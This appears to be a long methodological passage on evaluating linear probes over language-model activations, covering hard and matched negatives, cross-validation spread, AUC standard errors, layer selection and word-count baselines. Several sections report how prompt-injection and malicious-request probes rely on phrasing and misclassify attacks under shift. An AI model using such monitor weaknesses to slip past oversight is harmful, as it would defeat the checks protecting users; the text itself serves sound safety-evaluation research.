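When trained on easy negatives, the probe gives topic three times the weight it gives disclosure, because topic separates the classes better. Training on hard negatives reduces the weight on topic, which drops to zero if all the negatives are hard. The probe then does better against hard negatives but much worse against easy ones, because it no longer uses topic, which helped there. On a test set with half of each kind, reweighting the first row gives a predicted AUC of 0.79, and retraining on the same mix raises it to 0.82.

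Cross-validation on one corpus draws the training and test sets from the same mix of easy and hard negatives. Adding hard negatives makes the test harder, but training on them also makes the probe better at classifying them, so the two effects partly cancel.

Isolating the effect of training negatives requires varying them while keeping the test set fixed. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) did this with a text encoder, a model that turns answers into vectors so their similarity can be measured. The mean AUC was 0.679 before training, 0.705 after training with negatives from different questions, and 0.759 after training with wrong answers to the same question. The paper's explanation is that topic alone is often enough to separate answers to different questions. Training can change an encoder far more than it can change a probe on a frozen model, so the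 gain may not be the same size for probes.

*Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) reports a similar experiment on activation probes. A prompt injection is an instruction planted in material that an AI agent reads, such as a tool's output, to make the agent do something its user didn't ask for. In the usual training data, negatives differed from the attacks in their position in the conversation or in what the agent had just read, and none had the attacks' formatting. For each attack that used a formatted template, the researchers added a "clean twin" with the same position and tool output but no injection. They also added every moment of runs without an attack. The results below are medians over six models, on two groups of test data.

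| Test data | Training negatives | AUC | Clean twins wrongly flagged | Plain attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | Usual | 0.92 | 59% | 97% |
| Group A | With matched negatives | 0.98 | 17% | 96% |
| Group B | Usual | 0.91 | 39% | 89% |
| Group B | With matched negatives | 0.92 | 6% | 58% |

In group B, false alarms on clean twins fell by 33 percentage points, but the overall AUC rose by only 0.01. Judged by AUC alone, the new negatives would seem to have made almost no difference. The probe also caught far fewer plain attacks. Both drops could come partly from a general fall in scores relative to the alarm threshold, and separate AUCs for twins and for plain attacks would show how much. The clean runs may also account for some of the improvement, since they teach the probe that an attack can't be inferred from position.

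### Rewritten and unrelated negatives in PoolBench

*POOLBENCH* (Agarwal, 2026) compares 19 ways of pooling token vectors, using 17 concepts, 37,693 passages and three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Its corpus has two very different kinds of negative. For seven concepts, including hedging and causation, Agarwal made the negatives by removing or replacing the words that mark the concept in a positive passage. For the other ten, such as academic tone, the negatives are separate passages.

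The scores largely follow this division. All five concepts that Agarwal describes as scoring near chance use rewritten negatives, and all six near the ceiling use separate passages. The table gives examples for Llama 3.1 8B, using averaged token vectors.

| Concept | Positives | Negatives | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic tone | Scientific abstracts | Reddit posts | 1.00 |
| Bureaucratic style | US legislation | Yelp reviews | 1.00 |
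| Depression | Reddit posts on depression | Another mental-health collection, without depression markers | 1.00 |
| Deference | Polite texts | Neutral and impolite texts from the same dataset | 0.89 |
| Sentiment | Positive film reviews | Negative film reviews from the same dataset | 0.88 |
| Frustration | Reviews, Reddit posts and news | The same passages with frustration softened or removed | 0.87 |
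| Hedging | Abstracts, news and legislation | The same passages without hedges | 0.42 |
| Causation | Abstracts, news and legislation | The same passages without causal connectives | 0.41 |

Taking positive and negative passages from different domains lets a probe use the domain as a proxy for the concept. For example, a probe that only recognises scientific abstracts gets a perfect score for "academic tone". Agarwal gives the opposite explanation, that different domains prevent the probe from using this proxy. According to the list of sources, only six of the ten concepts draw their negatives from other sources, while sentiment, toxicity, deference and planning use the same sources for both classes.

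Depression is the example closest to self-harm. Its positives come from a dataset whose name suggests the text was cleaned, and its negatives from a different dataset. A difference in capitalization or punctuation between the two might be enough for a probe to reach an AUC of 1.00, regardless of what the model represents about depression.

Agarwal attributes the near-chance scores to a limit of the representations at the chosen layer. A small neural network did no better than the linear probe, and neither did a pooling rule that weights tokens by their influence on the output. These results make it less likely that a better probe or pooling rule would help. But all the tests used the same rewritten negatives, so they can't show whether the concept or the negatives caused the low scores.

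In an appendix, Agarwal tested for contamination by masking the words most strongly associated with a neighbouring concept, such as contrast when the target was hedging, and measuring the AUC again. Most scores hardly changed, so the probes weren't mainly detecting another concept from the list. But a probe can still distinguish an abstract from a Reddit post after a few words are masked, and Agarwal didn't swap one kind of negative for the other.

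Each concept in the benchmark has only one kind of negative, so the effect of the concept is almost completely confounded with the effect of how its negatives were made. The assignment wasn't random either. Agarwal used rewriting for concepts that depend on particular words or connectives, and these may be harder for a probe to detect in a passage of 300 to 500 tokens whichever kind of negative is used. Rewritten negatives don't always produce a low score, since frustration has them and its AUC is 0.87. Pairing hedged abstracts with unhedged Reddit posts, and scientific abstracts with casual rewrites of the same abstracts, could separate the two effects.

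The "near-chance" scores are also clearly below chance. Causation averages 0.389 over the three models, while a representation with no information about causation would score 0.5. The planned margin of error for one fold is only 0.028. Scores consistently below 0.5 suggest a problem in the evaluation.

One possible cause is that random folds separated passages from their rewrites. If a hedged passage is in the test fold and its unhedged rewrite is in the training folds, training lowers the rewrite's score, which also lowers the score of the nearly identical test passage. If the unhedged version is in the test fold, its score rises instead. In a rough calculation, this effect gives an AUC of about 0.41, assuming 700 pairs, identical activations within each pair, ten equally noisy dimensions and a difference-of-means probe. Keeping both versions in the same fold, as Mishra and colleagues did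 with their medical answers, would prevent this. Agarwal released the activations, so testing this explanation would take little computing.

If that is what happened, the low scores aren't evidence of the models' limits. The comparison of pooling rules is less affected because every rule was tested on the same corpus, but the results for these five concepts would need to be recomputed.

### Malicious requests with the harm removed

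Matched negatives can also test a probe after training. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used them to test probes that flag malicious requests to language models. The benign training texts came from Alpaca or Dolly, two collections of everyday instructions, and the malicious ones from safety datasets such as AdvBench. The probe was a support vector machine, another simple classifier, on the last token's activation in the last layer. Accuracy was at least 98% when the test texts came from the same datasets as the training texts.

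They then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content with something harmless while keeping the grammar and length. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Across three models and four safety datasets, the probes correctly labelled only 8 to 37% of these cleaned requests as benign and flagged the rest as malicious. Next, they had GPT-4o paraphrase the cleaned requests to remove the typical phrasing while keeping the harmless meaning. These are the accuracies for AdvBench, in per cent.

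| Model | Original | Cleaned | Cleaned and paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 99.0 | 24.4 | 82.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.5 | 20.6 | 96.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 99.5 | 26.4 | 99.8 |

(The paper's description of the set-up predicts that a probe with a real grasp of harm would do worse on the cleaned texts. That has the logic backwards, as the analysis of the paraphrased texts makes clear.)

The recovery after paraphrasing is good evidence that the probes relied heavily on phrasing. They also relied on single words. The probes wrongly flagged 40 to 80% of the questions in the safe part of XSTest, such as "How to kill a Python process". On the original data, simple word-count classifiers came close to the probes, with accuracies of 84 to 100%, and probes at the first layer already reached 94 to 98%.

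The training negatives are enough to explain why a probe would rely on style. Alpaca and Dolly differ from AdvBench in topic, vocabulary and phrasing as well as in harmfulness. The training data contain no harmless requests written in the style of malicious ones, so relying on style doesn't increase the probe's training error. The same problem can also make a probe label malicious requests benign. When Wang and colleagues trained a probe for Llama 3.1 70B on Alpaca and a dataset called ForbiddenQuestions, then tested it on AdvBench, it labelled 99.6% of the malicious requests benign. A likely reason is that the probe learned to tell questions from instructions, and AdvBench, like Alpaca, consists mostly of instructions.

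Wang and colleagues conclude that pattern-learning is inherent to probing, since logistic regression and a small neural network failed in the same way. This conclusion is too strong, because these classifiers were all trained on the same easy negatives. The experiments don't include the obvious test, which is to train a probe with cleaned requests among the negatives. Results from the clean twins in the prompt-injection study suggest that such training would help.

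They also argue that the models do understand harmfulness, because the models classified 96.5 to 100% of the original texts correctly when asked directly. But that test used the same easy contrast between everyday instructions and obviously harmful requests. Asking the models about the cleaned requests too would be more informative.

Accuracy also depends on a threshold. A probe could put most cleaned requests on the malicious side and still rank nearly all of them below the originals. In *SAEScientist-Bench*, the features chosen by one AI agent responded to 55% of the hard negatives, but their AUC against those negatives was 0.963 because they responded more strongly to the positives. An AUC for original against cleaned requests would show whether the malicious-input probes contain some signal of harm that accuracy misses.

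Shortcuts may not explain every failure on new data either. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) reports that in an earlier study by Fomin, classifiers of malicious inputs lost 8 to 16 AUC points on datasets they weren't trained on. That study found dataset-specific shortcuts among sparse-autoencoder features, but they did not cause the loss.

### Limits of matched negatives

If a researcher rewrites only the negatives, a probe can detect the rewriting. Wang and colleagues told GPT-4o to substitute harmless words that sound or look like the originals, giving the example of "lauder clothes" for "launder money". A model may register such a phrase as a typo or as nonsense. PoolBench's conditionality concept may show another trace of rewriting. On Llama, averaging over the whole passage gives an AUC of 0.42, but averaging over the last four tokens gives 0.75. It is not obvious why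 conditional statements would cluster at the end of a passage, and one possible explanation is that the rewritten passages stop at different places from the originals. The usual remedy is to rewrite the positives too, with instructions to preserve their meaning, so that both classes carry the same traces.

Editing negatives to match the positives can also remove differences that are part of the concept. Legal vocabulary is part of what makes a text formal in the legal sense, and first-person wording is part of what makes a post a disclosure. If the negatives share every feature that tends to accompany a concept, the probe tests a narrower concept than the one the researcher wanted to study. A low score then means that the model doesn't clearly represent this narrower concept, which may matter very little.

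An edit can also remove too little. Replacing "The river flooded because it had rained for a week" with "It had rained for a week. The river flooded." removes the connective, but the text still describes a cause. The second version is therefore a mislabelled negative if the label means causation. The label is correct if it means the explicit marking of causation, but a model that represents the meaning of the sentences would probably represent both versions similarly. This could explain some of the low scores in PoolBench.

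Matching each positive with its own rewrite affects the AUC less than one might expect, because the AUC compares every positive with every negative. With 300 positives and one rewrite of each, only 300 of the 90,000 pairs consist of a text and its own rewrite. Suppose scores vary between passages with a standard deviation of 1, each text's score has an additional random error with a standard deviation of 0.3, and originals score 0.5 higher than their rewrites on average. The AUC is then 0.63, but an original outscores its own rewrite 88% of the time. The share of originals that outscore their own rewrites is therefore worth reporting with the AUC. This share measures whether the probe responds to the edit, while the AUC also depends on how large that response is relative to the differences between passages.

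The right mix of negatives depends on the question. To test whether a model represents self-harm separately from general mental distress, the negatives should be posts about distress; recipes don't help. To monitor a platform, the negatives should resemble its traffic, most of which is easy to classify. Even then, the hard negatives need a separate score. If 1% of a million harmless posts are hard, and the monitor flags 30% of those and 0.1% of the rest, it raises 3,000 false alarms on hard negatives and 990 on easy ones. Hard negatives then cause three quarters of the false alarms but have only 1% of the weight in the overall AUC.

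### One AUC for each kind of negative

As with literal and exaggerating controls, a study should report a separate AUC for each kind of negative, the number of negatives of each kind, and the mix used in training. If the probe will be used as a monitor, the false alarm rate for each kind at a common threshold is also useful.

Annotators should again judge difficulty without seeing the probe's scores, since defining "hard" as whatever the probe got wrong would make the AUC against hard negatives low by construction. For a self-harm corpus, they could sort the negatives into everyday posts, posts about distress, and posts that mention self-harm without disclosing it.

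Comparing sets of positives requires the opposite, holding the negatives constant. David and Fomin studied whether adding a short instruction after a user's message helps a probe detect malicious inputs. They ranked the malicious texts from each of nine datasets against one shared pool of benign texts. A difference in AUC between two datasets then can't come from one having easier negatives, although it can still reflect how closely each dataset's style resembles the benign pool. The usual method, which uses each dataset's own negatives, was possible for only four of their benchmarks and gave different results. For one instruction and one model, it showed a gain of 2.4 AUC points, which they consider spurious. The gain against the shared pool was 0.8 points.

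## Sample size and the spread of AUC

A gain of 0.8 AUC points means little unless we know how much the score would change with a fresh sample of texts. Probing studies usually indicate this with the standard deviation across folds. For Llama 3.2-3B, Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros report an AUC of 0.804 ± 0.040 on X-Sensitive and 0.972 ± 0.011 on SH-Detection. They attribute both the higher score and the smaller spread to differences between the corpora. But a higher AUC and larger test folds reduce the spread whatever the quality of the labels.

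### What a spread over five folds measures

The 0.040 is the standard deviation of the AUCs from the five folds, so it measures how much the AUC varies from fold to fold. The reported AUC is the mean of the five, and its standard error would be 0.040/√5, or about 0.018, if the folds were independent.

The folds aren't independent, because any two of the five training sets share three quarters of their texts. *Rademacher upper bounds for cross-validation errors with an application to the lasso* (2020) notes this overlap for the general case. The five probes are therefore similar, and their spread is a poor guide to how much a probe trained on 320 new posts would differ. In *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, Bengio and Grandvalet (2004) proved that no estimator of the variance of a k-fold cross-validation estimate is unbiased for every distribution of data.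 They also found that estimates ignoring the overlap can be far too low.

*A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance* (O'Connell and Speiser, 2026) separates the effect a text has when it is in the test fold from its effect on the probes it helps to train. Formulas that treat the probe as fixed include only the first effect. For AUC, the part they leave out can be positive or negative. In a simulation scored by squared error on predicted probabilities, that part made up 45% of the main part of the variance.

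Fold spreads still have some value. *Estimating the standard error of cross-Validation-Based estimators of classifier performance* (Yousef, 2019) reports a simulation in which simple estimates, such as the variance among folds, worked better than the more rigorous estimator the paper proposes.

Five fold scores are also too few to estimate spread well. If the scores are independent and normally distributed, their standard deviation will be between 0.35 and 1.67 times the true value in 95% of cases. A true standard deviation of 0.05 could easily be estimated as 0.02 or 0.08.

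### A standard error from the AUC itself

Hanley and McNeil give a standard error that doesn't need folds. For an AUC of $A$ with $n_1$ positives and $n_0$ negatives,

$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{A(1-A) + (n_1-1)(Q_1-A^2) + (n_0-1)(Q_2-A^2)}{n_1 n_0}$$

$Q_1$ is the probability that two random positives both outrank one random negative, and $Q_2$ is the probability that one random positive outranks two random negatives. One can estimate both from the scores, but Hanley and McNeil found that the standard error depends almost entirely on $A$. They therefore offer a shortcut that assumes a particular shape (negative exponential) for the two score distributions:

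$$Q_1 = \frac{A}{2-A}, \qquad Q_2 = \frac{2A^2}{1+A}$$

For AUCs above 0.8, the shortcut gives slightly larger standard errors than other plausible shapes. In an example with 109 CT scans, it gives a standard error of 0.031, compared with 0.032 from the direct calculation.

The formula also explains why the spread shrinks as the AUC nears 1. $Q_1 - A^2$ is the variance, across negatives, of the share of positives ranked above each one. $Q_2 - A^2$ is the variance, across positives, of the share of negatives ranked below each one. At an AUC of 0.80, some positives outrank every negative and others outrank fewer than half, so the AUC depends a good deal on which posts are in the sample. Near 1, almost every positive outranks almost every negative, so swapping one post for another changes the AUC little. The two variances add up to 0.096 at an AUC of 0.804 and to 0.014 at 0.972.

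For Llama 3.2-3B on one fold of X-Sensitive, $Q_1$ is 0.672 and $Q_2$ is 0.717, so

$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{0.158 + 39 \times 0.026 + 39 \times 0.070}{1600} = 0.0024$$

and the standard error is 0.049. The fold's 1,600 pairs are worth only about 65 independent ones. On SH-Detection, with 60 posts per class and an AUC of 0.972, the standard error is 0.015.

| Model | X-Sensitive: AUC | Predicted spread | Reported spread | SH-Detection: AUC | Predicted spread | Reported spread |
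|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.703 | 0.058 | 0.016 | 0.923 | 0.026 | 0.017 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.808 | 0.049 | 0.040 | 0.952 | 0.020 | 0.011 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 0.804 | 0.049 | 0.040 | 0.972 | 0.015 | 0.011 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.817 | 0.048 | 0.050 | 0.969 | 0.016 | 0.012 |

Averaged over the four models, the predicted spread is 2.6 times as large on X-Sensitive as on SH-Detection, and the reported spread is 2.9 times as large. Most of this difference comes from the higher AUC on SH-Detection. With 40 posts per class instead of 60, the predicted spread for Llama 3.2-3B on SH-Detection would still be only 0.019. Cleaner labels may be one reason for the higher AUC, but the smaller spread isn't separate evidence of them, because any corpus with these scores and fold sizes would have roughly the same spread.

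Seven of the eight reported spreads are below the prediction. The shortcut slightly overestimates the spread, and a standard deviation calculated from five values underestimates it by 6% on average, or by 16% if the software divides by five instead of four. The four models also classified the same posts, so the seven shortfalls are not independent.

Qwen's spread on X-Sensitive is unusually low, at little more than a quarter of the predicted value. Five independent folds would give a spread that low only about 1% of the time. However, one value this low among eight is not very surprising, and it is no reason to trust Qwen's AUC more than the others.

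Chance does not explain the difference in AUC between the corpora, although it explains the difference in spread fairly well. Dividing the spreads predicted by the same formula by √5 gives approximate standard errors for the means, and the four gaps in AUC are 6 to 8 standard errors. For Llama 3.2-3B, the gap is 0.168 with a 95% margin of about 0.045. These estimates leave out the variation from refitting the probe. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) recommends multiplying the single-split error by 1.4 when one AUC is computed from the pooled scores of all folds. The self-harm study averages its folds instead, but even with that correction the smallest gap would be more than 4 standard errors.

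### More dimensions than posts

The four models have between 1,024 and 3,072 numbers per activation, or two to ten per training post. Many boundaries therefore separate the training posts perfectly, and the penalty on large weights determines which one the probe learns.

Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros used the same penalty setting, $C = 1$, for every model but did not normalise the activations. If one model's activations are 100 times as large as another's, its probe can produce the same scores with weights a hundredth as large, which makes the penalty 10,000 times smaller. This is equivalent to using $C = 10{,}000$ on the smaller activations. The same setting therefore penalises some probes much more heavily than others, which could explain part of the difference between models. Using the training folds both to scale every coordinate to unit variance and to choose $C$ would remove most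 of the problem.

High dimension also makes the score depend on the number of training posts. Suppose the classes differ by two standard deviations along one direction, so the best possible AUC is 0.921. A difference-of-means probe estimates that direction from $n$ training posts per class, in a space of $D$ equally noisy dimensions. The separation on new posts is then about $4/\sqrt{4 + 2D/n}$ standard deviations. The table converts this to AUC.

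| Noisy dimensions | 320 training posts | 480 training posts | 3,200 training posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.915 | 0.917 | 0.921 |
| 100 | 0.891 | 0.901 | 0.918 |
| 1,000 | 0.757 | 0.790 | 0.891 |

Going from 320 to 480 posts raises AUC by 0.002 to 0.033. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so realistic cases are probably closer to the upper rows. Under this rough model, SH-Detection's larger training sets explain only a small part of a gap of 0.144 or more. In the bottom row, though, the probe scores far below what the activations would allow, and a researcher could mistake the effect of too few posts for a weak representation.

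The amount of data can also change which kind of probe looks best. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) compares truthfulness probes on Qwen2.5 models of seven sizes. With 100 labels, probes that read the last token worked best. With 10,000 labels, probes with learned weights over the last few positions had an error 0.025 to 0.046 lower. A corpus of 400 posts is much closer in size to the 100-label case, so its results may not hold for larger probing datasets.

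Having fewer posts also increases the upward bias in Cohen's *d* when it is measured on the same texts used to compute the class means. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* warns that such estimates are badly inflated once there are about as many dimensions as examples.

### The luck of the best layer

Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros chose each model's layer on the same folds that they used to score it, which inflates the reported AUC. If all 28 layers of a model had the same true AUC and independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.022, roughly the standard error for X-Sensitive as a whole, the best layer would score 0.044 too high on average. Real errors are strongly correlated because every layer processes the same posts. With a correlation of 0.9, the average excess would be 0.014.

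On SH-Detection, where the standard error is about 0.007, the same calculation gives an excess of 0.004. Layer selection therefore inflates AUC more on X-Sensitive, and correcting for it would slightly widen the gap between the two datasets. The bias matters more when the true signal is weak, as in the medical probes that Mishra and colleagues trained on shuffled labels.

The last layer scored highest for all four models on X-Sensitive, so the choice of layer in the self-harm study is probably not just luck. It is still surprising, because *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* found the best layer at 64 to 80% of the depth for every model size, and *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* advises against ever using the last layer. Those two papers probed other concepts, so self-harm may be different.

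Nested cross-validation removes the bias. For each of the five outer folds, the researcher runs a second cross-validation within the 320 training posts, picks the layer that scores best, refits the probe at that layer and scores it once on the outer fold. With 28 layers and five inner folds, this requires 705 small fits instead of 140, but takes little compute once the activations are on disk.

Other studies chose layers more simply. *PRISM* (2026), a study of interventions on models that call tools, chose each layer on a separate validation set and kept it fixed for the final test. Agarwal chose the layer for PoolBench using plain mean pooling on the training data, so that the choice would not favour whichever pooling rule performed best.

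### How many texts a comparison needs

Hanley and McNeil also calculated the sample sizes needed to compare two AUCs. A one-sided test at the 5% level needs 176 positives and 176 negatives for each AUC to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 0.825 and 0.900. By the same formula, detecting the smaller difference between Llama 3.2-3B's 0.804 and Gemma's 0.817 on X-Sensitive would take about 7,000 of each, but the whole corpus has only about 240 self-harm tweets.

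Those numbers apply when the two models process separate sets of posts. When both process the same posts, a hard post tends to lower both scores, and part of the error cancels in the difference. If each AUC has a standard error of 0.022, the standard error of the difference is 0.031 with separate posts. With the same posts and a correlation of 0.8 between the two AUCs, it falls to 0.014. *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (1983) shows how to estimate this correlation. The difference of 0.013 between Llama and Gemma is less than even the smaller standard error of 0.014.

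In *On the data requirements of probing*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) used simulation to estimate how many test sentences are needed to detect a difference between two probes. They repeatedly drew test sentences and counted how often a significance test, based on the sentences that only one probe got right, found a difference. A sample of 256 sentences was enough to distinguish BERT from a deliberately damaged copy, where accuracies differed by 9 to 15 points. On verb tense, BERT and GloVe, an older set of word vectors, differed by only 1 to 5 points, and 1,024 sentences were too few to distinguish them but 4,096 were enough.

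Zhu and colleagues also recommend training-set sizes based on a bound from learning theory, but they miscount the possible probes. If a probe has $D+1$ weights and each can take $2^{32}$ values, there are $(2^{32})^{D+1}$ possible probes, but the paper uses $2^{32} \times (D+1)$. Correcting this raises the recommended size in their 4,096-dimension example from 40,000 texts to about 70 million. The paper's simulations don't depend on the bound, so they are a better guide to sample size.

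Their test requires both probes to classify the same texts, and they leave comparisons between tasks as an open problem. The comparison of X-Sensitive with SH-Detection is between tasks. No post in one corpus has a counterpart in the other, so pairing can't reduce the error of the gap between them, although it can help when comparing one model's gap with another's.

Agarwal set the smallest difference of interest for PoolBench before running the experiment, which is good practice. The threshold was 0.05, based on a 95% margin of 0.0276 for one fold with 140 passages per class. That margin seems too small, because 0.0276 is the Hanley and McNeil standard error at an AUC of 0.78, about the benchmark's average for its better pooling rules. The 95% margin would be 0.054. PoolBench's below-chance scores are too low to be explained by this wider margin. Averaging over five folds and comparing pooling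 rules on the same passages make the comparisons more precise than they would be with a single fold.

### Better intervals

The first step for the self-harm comparison would be to draw 200 positives and 200 controls from SH-Detection many times and repeat the whole procedure on each draw. The training sets and test folds would then be the same size as on X-Sensitive.

It also helps to repeat the cross-validation with new random folds and average the scores. Five-fold cross-validation compares posts only within the same fold, which on X-Sensitive means 8,000 of the 40,000 possible pairs, so each score depends somewhat on the split. The spread of the repeated scores is not a standard error for the AUC, however. O'Connell and Speiser show that it measures only the noise from splitting, and that more repeats do not reduce the uncertainty from having only 400 posts.

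A bootstrap over texts measures the uncertainty in the AUC. The researcher draws 400 posts with replacement, repeats the layer selection and cross-validation, and records the AUC, then repeats the whole procedure perhaps 1,000 times. All copies of a post must stay in the same fold, or the probe would be tested on posts it was trained on. To compare two models, the researcher uses the same draws for both and records the difference in AUC for each draw. *Assessment of Multiple-Biomarker Classifiers* (2019) describes a smoother method related to cross-validation that estimates both the average performance and its uncertainty from one set of bootstrap samples, and accounts for limited training data as well as limited test data.

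Near an AUC of 1, the confidence interval should not be symmetric. Hanley and McNeil found that estimates near 1 have a longer tail towards 0.5, especially when the sample is equivalent to so few independent pairs that fewer than five are expected to be misranked. For Llama 3.2-3B, the expected number of misranked pairs is about 3 in one fold of SH-Detection and 16 in the whole corpus, so a symmetric interval is acceptable for the overall score but not for a single fold.

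If several texts come from the same author, thread or template, the bootstrap should draw whole groups, as Mishra and colleagues did with the facts behind their medical questions. In *PRISM*, for example, each model's 2,560 validation responses came from only 16 scenarios in 11 families. When the researchers resampled the families 10,000 times, 3,491 of the resamples contained only one class and had no valid score. A resample of 11 families misses any particular one 35% of the time, so all the examples of one class probably came from a single family. *PRISM* cautions that even narrow intervals from the remaining resamples are little evidence of whether the chosen layer is reliable.

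Published intervals for probes often reflect sources of variation other than the choice of texts. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* resamples the three random seeds used for each setting, which allows only ten distinct combinations per setting and leaves out the sampling of test texts. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* reports intervals for its probes that show how much the test error would vary if one trained another 100 seeds and picked the best, while the intervals for its language-model classifiers reflect only the finite test set. The probes' intervals are typically wider because, at those test-set sizes, the choice of seed adds more variance than the choice of test texts. The wider intervals do not mean that the probes' error rates are less precisely known.

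## Surface cues, baselines and control tasks

Surface cues such as keywords, text length or source style can inflate a probe's score. A narrow confidence interval doesn't rule this out, because nearly every bootstrap sample contains the same cues. Sentence templates can also supply such cues, and copies of test texts in the training set have a similar effect.

### How much a cue can add

Suppose a word occurs in a share $p$ of the positives and a share $q$ of the controls. A classifier that only checks for this word has

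$$\text{AUC} = \tfrac12 + \tfrac{p-q}{2}$$

If "suicidal" occurred in 60% of the positives and 5% of the controls (invented figures), checking for that word alone would give an AUC of 0.775. The four probes in the self-harm study scored between 0.703 and 0.817 on X-Sensitive, so a single word could do about as well.

Length can be just as strong a cue. *Sentence Ambiguity, Grammaticality and Complexity Probes* (Bhattacharya, Zouhar and Bojar, 2022) probed language models for whether people find a sentence complex. In its English data, complex sentences averaged about 25 words and simple ones about 14. If lengths in each class had a standard deviation of 8 words, length alone would give an AUC of 0.83.

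Weak cues can also add up, so someone checking them one at a time might dismiss cues that are predictive together. For example, ten independent features with an AUC of 0.58 each would reach 0.74 when combined, if their scores are normally distributed.

Templates make cues easy to learn because the same few words recur in the same positions. BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs for testing grammar, contrasts "There was a rug disappearing" with "There was every rug disappearing", and a classifier can tell them apart by the word "every" alone. Bhattacharya and colleagues found that a classifier using only word counts did well on 19 of BLiMP's 26 syntax tasks and almost perfectly on most of its semantics tasks. They advise against using such datasets for probing.

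Copies shared by the training and test sets inflate the score in a different way. Suppose a share $r$ of the test posts in each class have a copy in the training folds. In the worst case, the probe ranks every copied positive above all the controls and every copied control below all the positives. If its AUC on the remaining pairs is $A$, the overall AUC is

$$1-(1-r)^2(1-A)$$

If 20% of test examples were copies of training examples, a probe with a true AUC of 0.75 would score 0.84. Reposts, song lyrics and standard helpline messages are likely to recur in a self-harm corpus, so near-copies should be removed or kept in the same fold.

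### Memorisable items in edge probing

Probes often do almost as well on a model with random weights as on a trained one, and repeated items may explain part of this. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, compared ELMo, a language model from 2018, with a copy whose upper layers had random weights. On four of seven tasks, the probe's accuracy was less than 4 percentage points higher on the trained model than on the copy.

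In edge probing, a classifier receives the vectors of one or two marked phrases and predicts a grammatical or semantic label, such as a part of speech. In *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023) examined 17 datasets and counted the test items that a classifier could get right by remembering the training items. These made up 98% of test items for part of speech in OntoNotes, a large annotated corpus, and 3% for SemEval, a dataset of relations between nouns.

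They then trained probes on BERT and RoBERTa and on versions of both with random weights. They tested each probe on the whole test set and again without the memorisable items. The table gives the percentage accuracy of linear probes on BERT. The values for all items were calculated from the drops they report.

| Dataset | Memorisable items | Pretrained, all items | Pretrained, filtered | Random weights, all items | Random weights, filtered |
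|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OntoNotes, part of speech | 98 | 97 | 82 | 62 | 17 |
| CoNLL-2003, names | 87 | 97 | 88 | 83 | 54 |
| Penn Treebank, dependency prediction | 68 | 69 | 64 | 66 | 63 |
| SemEval, relations | 3 | 56 | 55 | 23 | 22 |

When memorisable items were removed, the random-weight models lost a larger share of their accuracy than the pretrained ones on 11 of the 17 datasets. Four of the other six had few memorisable items. The last two were datasets for predicting grammatical dependencies, where 42% and 68% of the items were memorisable but removing them hardly separated the models. Memorisation therefore explains only part of the puzzle.

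The comparison with earlier work is also inexact, because Voita and Titov kept ELMo's trained word vectors and randomised only the layers above them, while Ray Choudhury and Kalra randomised everything. That may be one reason their random-weight BERT was already 35 points behind on parts of speech before they removed any items.

The reported memorisation rates also don't fit the paper's definition. Ray Choudhury and Kalra define a memorisable item as one that appears in the training data with only one label. A classifier that follows each word's label frequencies in training would get all of those items right, yet it got only 65% on the dataset where 98% are supposedly memorisable. The 98% more likely counts items that appear in training with the correct label at least once. If so, the filtered test set consists of new words and of familiar words with a tag they never had in training. Remembering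 a familiar word then leads to the wrong answer, which partly explains the 17% score for random weights.

### Four baselines

A baseline is a second score from the same texts and folds, with one ingredient of the probe missing.

| Baseline | What the probe's lead over it measures |
|---|---|
| Classifier on word counts | Everything beyond which words occur, including word order, context and knowledge of synonyms |
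| Probe on the input embeddings, averaged over the text | What the model's layers add by combining words in context |
| Probe on the same model with random weights | What pretraining adds to the architecture |
| Probe trained and tested on shuffled labels | How far the score exceeds what the procedure produces without any signal |

The word-count classifier is the baseline that takes the least compute, and it is often the most revealing. Bhattacharya and colleagues probed for ambiguity with 461 image captions that contain ambiguous verbs and 461 random captions. Chance accuracy was 50%. One BERT probe reached 75%, and the word-count classifier scored 9 points higher. They conclude that the models don't encode ambiguity in an accessible way. An alternative explanation is that the ambiguous captions came from a search for particular verbs, so a list of those verbs would nearly solve the task,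 and the result is mostly evidence about the corpus.

For sentence complexity, the best probe reached 86%, while a classifier using word counts scored 48%, which is about chance. That is surprising, because the complex sentences are nearly twice as long as the simple ones. The word-count classifier probably missed this difference because it used TF-IDF, which normally scales every text's vector to the same size and so hides the text's length. Most of the 38-point gap could therefore come from length, so researchers should also run a baseline that uses only length.

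A word-count classifier would also be a useful baseline for the self-harm study, where the average probe's AUC rose by about 0.17 from X-Sensitive to SH-Detection. If the classifier's AUC rose by about as much, a difference in vocabulary could explain the gap.

Input embeddings are the vectors that a model assigns to tokens before its first layer. Unlike word counts, they place related words close together, so a probe that has learned from "suicidal" can give a similar score to a related word absent from the training posts. On ELMo, Voita and Titov got 91.3% for parts of speech from the embeddings alone and 97.8% from the first layer above them. The baseline must average these embeddings over the text. The self-harm probes read the last token, but its input embedding contains no information about the rest of the post, so a baseline that used only that token would be unfairly weak. For this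 reason, Bhattacharya and colleagues got exactly 50% when they read a single special token before the first layer.

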